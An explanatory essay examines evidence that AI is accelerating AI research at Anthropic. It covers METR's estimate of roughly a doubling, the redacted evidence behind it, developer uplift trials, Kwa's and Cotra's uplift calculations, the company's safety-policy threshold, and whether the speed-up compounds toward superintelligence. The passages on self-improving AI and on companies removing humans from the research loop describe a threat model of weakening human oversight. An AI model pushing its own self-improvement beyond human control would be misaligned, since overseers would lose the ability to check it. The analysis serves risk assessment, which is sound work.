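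On this account, two companies each sped up once, about a year apart, and each led the field afterwards, but the best models in the world did not speed up twice. Suppose OpenAI's pace goes from 7 points a year to 14 in 2024, and Anthropic's from 8 to 16 in late 2025. Each company has doubled its pace, but the record, which follows OpenAI first and Anthropic later, rises at 14 points a year and then at 16, so its pace increases by only a seventh.

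Nostalgebraist therefore suspects that METR measured the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation better than it fits a doubling across the field, but it is higher than catching up would produce in the example.

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. That doesn't fully answer the objection, since a company can give reinforcement learning a larger share of its computing power while the total grows at the old rate. METR saw how much computing power went into each kind of training, so it may have been able to check this, but readers can't because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence.

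Another critic, Grendel1209 (2026), argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that if AI tools had helped double Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should show a similar speedup, because its models are not far behind. OpenAI's figures from November show that its researchers' use of AI had grown about tenfold since July, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped rising.

This raises some doubt, but experiments are an input to research, like papers or chips, and better tools may help people choose fewer, more useful ones. A trend in the scores of OpenAI's own unreleased models would be a much better comparison.

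### The evidence readers cannot see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and could disclose where a redaction mattered. It reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. dprkay quotes a passage in which a researcher's preferred explanation for the speed-up is redacted, showing only that it is a factor other than AI. METR wrote that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

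Anthropic made the redactions because the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The company's argument has some force, since a public account of how to speed up AI research would be most useful to its competitors, but it doesn't help readers who want to know whether the number is right.

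Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting at a stronger case than it could publish, and that the US Congress should ask for the full version. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were still quite unsure. METR's overall judgement of about 2 is close to the 1.9 it got from the AECI alone, so the redacted evidence doesn't seem to have changed the central estimate much, though it may explain why METR gave less weight to the lower figures of 1.1 and 1.4.

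Even after a full release, METR's conclusion would still cover only well-specified tasks, meaning those that a program or a language model can grade. Making software pass its tests is one such task. Progress on less well-specified tasks, such as deciding which experiment is worth running, could have sped up less or not at all. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR could not exclude overfitting, in which a model becomes good at the particular tests without improving as much elsewhere. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation.

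Even so, several readers thought the result important. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists the redactions and the range of estimates but still considers the central finding significant. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calls the result the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the full version. Cotra's judgment depends largely on METR's view that AI itself now causes most of the speed-up, a claim that is less certain than the speed-up itself.

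### Anthropic's August risk report

In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had already acknowledged that AI was significantly speeding up its research, but it put the factor below 2. The factor matters because the company's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress.

METR also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", a doubt that the public wording did not convey.

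METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, just under 2. The 95% interval around METR's own AECI estimate is more than forty times as wide as the gap between 1.97 and 2, so measurements of this kind cannot distinguish the two values. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

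METR and Anthropic disagreed more about the pace than the danger. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as the assessment. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had objected to Anthropic's evidence before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and accepted its conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also complained that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all of the research itself.

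The August report addressed that possibility, but outsiders had to wait for a correction. Brinsa argues that such delays matter more when a company's models help build their successors. Anthropic's trend line, rising at 29 points a year, gained another 9 points between 15 July and METR's review on 5 November.

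## Working out how much of a speed-up AI itself causes

Whether Anthropic's faster pace will last depends on what caused it. If ability rises with the logarithm of training compute, a company that normally multiplies its compute by five each year can double its pace for one year by multiplying it by 25. It probably can't get enough chips to do that again, so its pace then falls back. Todd points out that a jump like this only brings later abilities forward.

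If a speed-up comes from AI doing research, the pace might keep rising without any unusual purchase of chips, because each better model would speed up work on the next. Researchers have tried to measure AI's contribution by questioning and timing the people who use it, counting what those people produce, and inferring it from the pace of progress.

### Asking developers and timing them

Asking people how much faster AI makes them is easy, but their answers can be badly wrong. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task, and the developers recorded how long the work took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

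The trial tested early-2025 tools with developers who knew their own code very well, so it is weak evidence about the effect of AI in late 2026. It is still a good reason to distrust self-reports, because the developers were wrong even about whether AI had helped.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown. In February 2026, METR called these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

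Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to half an hour each, so the total falls from 20 hours to 14, a saving of 30%. If the developer leaves those four tasks out of the trial, the trial will show no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken, and one developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR thinks AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but it regards the second trial as very weak evidence of how much more.

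A newer design compares one AI model with another, so nobody has to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from late November, every participant had eight hours of working time to make the same program run faster. The program fine-tunes a model, which means giving a trained model further training. METR randomly assigned participants to use Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, or Claude Fable 5, released in June. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

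The pilot doesn't show how fast either group would have been without AI, and it covers a single task with a clear measure of success. But METR could repeat the comparison each time a new model comes out and multiply the results. Three or four comparisons would begin to show whether AI's help to researchers is growing faster, which no survey has shown convincingly.

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In a March 2026 survey, their median answer was that AI had quadrupled their output. Brinsa reports that in October, staff voted with emoji in informal Slack polls, and the average answer for the best internal model was about 12 times. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

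The meaning of "four times" is also unclear. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes several possibilities. AI might be as valuable to the company as having every employee think, write and talk four times as fast. It might instead be as valuable as having four times as many employees, which is worth much less because they would have to coordinate. Or last week's work might have taken four times as long without AI, although nobody would have bothered to do much of it by hand. In the spring, Greenblatt guessed that AI was worth about as much as making everyone 1.55 times as fast.

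### Counting code

Records of finished work don't depend on anyone's memory. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's typical engineer merged (added to the shared codebase) eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

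In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what the eightfold figure implies for researcher uplift, the factor by which AI tools multiply a researcher's effective output. Kwa uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for something that takes more than one input to produce:

*Y* = *N*^*β* × *O*^(1 − *β*)

Here *Y* is research output, *N* is the amount of code, *O* is the amount of everything else (thinking, planning, writing and talking), and *β* is the share of time researchers spent coding before they had AI. If the amount of code rises by a factor of *M* and everything else stays the same, the uplift is *M*^*β*. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, which gives an uplift of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

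The uplift depends heavily on that assumption. It would be 2 if researchers spent a third of their time coding, and 4.3 if they spent 70%. Kwa chose a half because it was roughly the median answer among people Kwa asked.

How easily code can replace other kinds of research work matters much less. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas formula. If *σ* is lower, extra code helps little without more of the other work, and if it is higher, code can largely replace that work. Kwa calculated what each value would imply if the total amount of code rose eightfold.

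| Elasticity (*σ*) | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

In the first row, researchers finish their coding quickly and spend the time they save on other work. To produce eight times as much code in a third of the time, they must be coding at more than 20 times their old speed. In the last row, they spend most of the day coding, so a smaller speed-up produces the same amount of code. The difference in coding speed and the difference in time spent coding nearly cancel out, so the uplift stays close to 2.8.

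The count of lines of code is the weaker part of the estimate, because AI may write more lines than a person would to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing eight by 1.8 gives about 4.4 times as much useful code. Kwa also thinks AI probably speeds up routine code more than code where mistakes would be serious. With both corrections, the uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1.

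Researchers may also be writing programs that hardly matter. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete second version of a project's statistics made for one check. Some people may code more because it has become fun.

On the other hand, Kwa's formula leaves out AI's help with work other than coding. If AI makes that work 1.3 times as fast, an uplift of 2.8 becomes 3.2. Wordier code also can't explain the whole rise in output. AI already wrote most of the code at the end of 2025, when each person produced 2.5 times as much code as before, and that figure still rose to 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 in the second.

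Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, and Kwa considers anything below 2 unlikely. Kwa acknowledges at the start of the note that others at METR disagree with its assumptions and conclusion. An uplift below 2 doesn't seem that unlikely. For example, the simple formula gives 1.8 if researchers used to spend 40% of their time coding and AI writes 1.8 times as many lines for the same job.

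### METR's estimate of 80%

Even a good estimate of researcher uplift would not show how much faster the company improves its models, because research also takes computing power. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR judged the causes of the faster pace more directly. Bot Mutiny reports that METR guessed AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

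METR was much less sure of the 80% figure than of its finding that training compute hadn't caused the speed-up, and Anthropic redacted some of the reasons. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

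The 80% applies only to the pace in October 2026. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, so AI's share of the extra progress over the whole year must be smaller. AI was also still mostly helping people and could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

There is also a gap in what METR ruled out. Training compute is only part of a company's computing power, and researchers use another part to try out ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

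*L*^0.55 × *E*^0.45

where *L* is research labour, from people and AI together, and *E* is the computing power available for experiments. If AI doubles *L* and the company responds by doubling *E*, progress doubles. The extra labour contributes a factor of 1.46 and the extra computing power a factor of 1.37, so labour gets 55% of the credit. Applied to METR's 80%, this gives AI 44% of the acceleration and experiment compute 36%, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of the argument.

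Tadepalli assumes that each extra unit of computing power costs the same, however much the company uses. In practice, Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or take them away from training and from paying customers. AI's share would return to 80% if the cost of each extra unit rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Tadepalli infers the growth in experiment compute from what a sensible company would do, and Anthropic has not published the actual figures.

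METR and Tadepalli could both be right, depending on what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then none of the 80% would have happened without AI. Tadepalli's split is more useful for forecasting, though, because progress that needs more chips will slow when chips run short.

### Cotra's calculation

If AI did double Anthropic's pace, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates their speed-up in three steps.

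The first step separates software from training compute. A company improves its models by training them with more computing power and by finding better methods, which let it get more out of the same computing power. Suppose better methods normally supply a share *s* of the progress and training compute supplies the rest. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the total doubles when

*s* × *x* + (1 − *s*) = 2

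where *x* is the speed-up in software. Solving for *x* gives 1 + 1/*s*. If software supplies two thirds of progress, it has to advance 2.5 times as fast, and if it supplies half, 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because the speed-up may be smaller than METR's estimate and AI may not have caused all of it.

The second step is to calculate how much more labour the software speed-up would require. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments count equally, so the rate of software progress is proportional to the square root of each. If experiment compute grows only at its old rate, labour has to increase by the square of the software speed-up. Doubling the rate of software progress therefore requires 4 times the labour, and tripling it requires 9 times.

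The third step allows for diminishing returns. Researchers tend to find the easier improvements first, so each new one takes more work. At the old pace, growth in staff and computing power made up for this. At a faster pace, the easy ideas run out sooner while the company still hires at about the old rate, so AI has to do the additional work. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary uplift is about 10.

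A made-up case shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that at the old pace research becomes 50% harder every year, and that growth in staff and computing power exactly keeps up. After six months at 2.5 times the old pace, researchers have used up 15 months' worth of ideas. Research is now 1.66 times as hard as at the start, but staff and computing power have grown only enough to offset a factor of 1.22. This leaves a shortfall of a factor of 1.36, which only labour can fill. Because progress depends on the square root of labour, labour has to rise by a further factor of 1.84, the square of 1.36. The total increase in labour needed is therefore 11.5 times, compared with 6.25 times at the start. If research gets only 20% harder every year, the total is 8.2 times.

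Cotra describes a tenfold uplift as equivalent to everyone at Anthropic living through ten days of work for each day that passes outside. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The share given to labour makes the largest difference. Greenblatt prefers 0.55 but considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows how much research labour has to increase for each share, before allowing for diminishing returns. The increases in the middle column would double overall progress if software supplies two thirds of it.

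| Labour's share | Software 2 times as fast | Software 2.5 times as fast | Software 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 times | 21 times | 39 times |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 times | 6.3 times | 9 times |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 3.5 times | 5.3 times | 7.4 times |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 3.7 times | 4.8 times |

So the same doubling takes anywhere from less than 4 to more than 20 times as much labour. Greenblatt's figures give 5.3, and Redwood Research puts the equivalent figure in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, at about 8. Anthropic gave a far higher estimate in April, when its system card for Claude Mythos Preview stated that a doubling would require about ten times the uplift it had observed. If the observed uplift was the fourfold gain from the staff survey, a doubling would require a fortyfold uplift, which fits these formulas only if labour's share is about a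 quarter. Greenblatt was very sceptical of Anthropic's estimate.

Software's share of progress is no better known. Researchers estimate it from how much computing power models of different dates need to reach the same performance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Much of the progress credited to better algorithms may come from better data. Some software improvements also bring larger gains in models trained with more computing power. Part of the progress then depends on both, so the simple sum in Cotra's first step doesn't hold. If software supplied only a third of progress, software progress would have to be 4 times as fast to double the total rate, and labour would have to rise 16-fold.

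Extra experiment compute would instead lower the estimate. If Anthropic gave its researchers twice as much of it as the old trend implied, the labour needed would fall by half, from 6.3 times to 3.1 times. This is Tadepalli's argument again, and it would mean that AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers much less than Cotra thinks.

The doubling is uncertain too. If software accounts for two thirds of progress and labour has an exponent of a half, a 1.3-fold speed-up, METR's low figure, requires only about twice the labour, while a threefold speed-up, its high figure, requires 16 times as much.

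Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 12 in October, which Cotra finds encouraging for the estimate. This is weak support, because the 2025 trial showed how far off such reports can be, and the estimate's range is so wide that almost any answer from the staff would have fit it. Without diminishing returns, an uplift of 12 would make overall progress about 2.6 times as fast, which is more than METR's central estimate.

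The same formula gives a speed-up of about 1.5 for Kwa's figure of 2.8. That figure is for the spring, when the models were weaker, and counts only help with coding, so it doesn't contradict a higher one for October. The calculation is most useful for showing that researcher uplift has to be well above 2 before overall progress doubles. If AI makes engineers three times as productive, that doesn't mean models will improve three times as fast.

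### Anthropic's threshold

These estimates bear on the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects its models to improve at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and if the speed-up plausibly comes from AI automating the research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

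In early November, about three months after putting the speed-up below 2, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The statement was in its S-1, the document an American company files before first selling shares to the public. METR had called it plausible that the July models were already past the threshold, and Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had crossed it.

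The wording favours Cotra in two ways. The company only has to expect a doubling, so a pace that has reached 1.9 times and is still rising would be enough. AI also only has to be a plausible cause, and a guess of 80% from people who saw the internal records easily meets that standard.

The ratio may be lower than 1.9 for two reasons. First, the policy compares the new pace with the fastest sustained pace of the past, while METR compared it with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's models improved unusually fast for part of that time, the right ratio is lower. Second, if Tadepalli is right about experiment compute, a good part of the speed-up came from an input the policy excludes. Anthropic seems more likely than not to have met the threshold, but the evidence can't rule out a figure of 1.5.

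### Compounding or bottlenecks

AI's speed-up of research could compound because the models doing the research are also its product. Cotra argues that if AI keeps speeding up the people who improve it, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Mowshowitz reads METR's findings similarly, and emphasises that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further.

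Whether the loop speeds up depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to research and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Suppose software takes six months to become twice as efficient, and each doubling lets AI supply twice as much research labour. If experiment compute stays fixed and labour's share is a half, each doubling multiplies the rate of research by the square root of 2, or about 1.41. If each doubling takes 10% more research than the last, the next three doublings take 4.7, 3.6 and 2.8 months. If each takes 60% more, they take 6.8, 7.7 and 8.7 months, so progress slows even though AI keeps getting better at research.

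With a labour share of 0.3, each doubling multiplies the rate of research by only 1.23, so progress slows if each doubling takes over 23% more research than the last. Much of the argument about compounding therefore depends on the labour share, which is also what makes Cotra's uplift so uncertain. Greenblatt trusts the formula only for increases of up to about 30 times. Beyond that, researchers might have more good ideas than they could ever test, and extra labour would add almost nothing.

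Even then, progress would continue, because computing power grows too. Kwa estimates that it grows about threefold a year, which by Greenblatt's formula raises the rate of research 1.6-fold a year without any help from AI. Harder problems would offset some of that gain, as they did before 2025.

People can also be a bottleneck. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a process that hasn't been sped up limits how much faster the whole can get. If a project takes ten days and AI does nine days' worth of the work almost instantly, the project still takes a day, so it can be at most ten times as fast. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude spends about 80% of its session time waiting for a person to reply.

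The same rule explains why a company would want to remove its people from the process. In the ten-day project, halving the remaining day of human work doubles the speed of the whole project, while halving it at the start would have saved only 5% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies to do this. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, though people still chose the broad directions and made the most important decisions. That share doesn't measure uplift, because an AI that does 90% of the work may save much less than 90% of the time if people have to check it all.

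METR found no bottleneck, which is good evidence for the near future because it talked to the people who would have noticed one. But Lorica says the finding covers only the next year. During that time, Anthropic may be able to move chips from other uses to experiments, which would postpone a shortage but not prevent it. Outsiders can't tell how close any bottleneck was because of the redactions.

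Some limits may already be affecting OpenAI, where the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped rising by November. Its research organisation was then using 5.7 AI agent workdays for each human researcher's workday, according to Pistillo and colleagues. A shortage of computing power could explain why the extra labour didn't lead to more experiments, but so could a choice to run fewer, better ones, and the published figures don't show which.

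*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track how researchers spend their time, how computing power is divided between uses, and how the research budget is split between equipment and people. These records would show whether labour or computing power was holding research back. They would not show how much faster research would go with more of either, which is why the essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls for direct tests. A company could, for instance, give similar teams the same AI tools but different amounts of computing power for three months. If the teams with a quarter of the computing power made nearly as much progress as the others, the case for compounding would be much stronger. If they made about half as much, labour's share would be close to Cotra's assumption.
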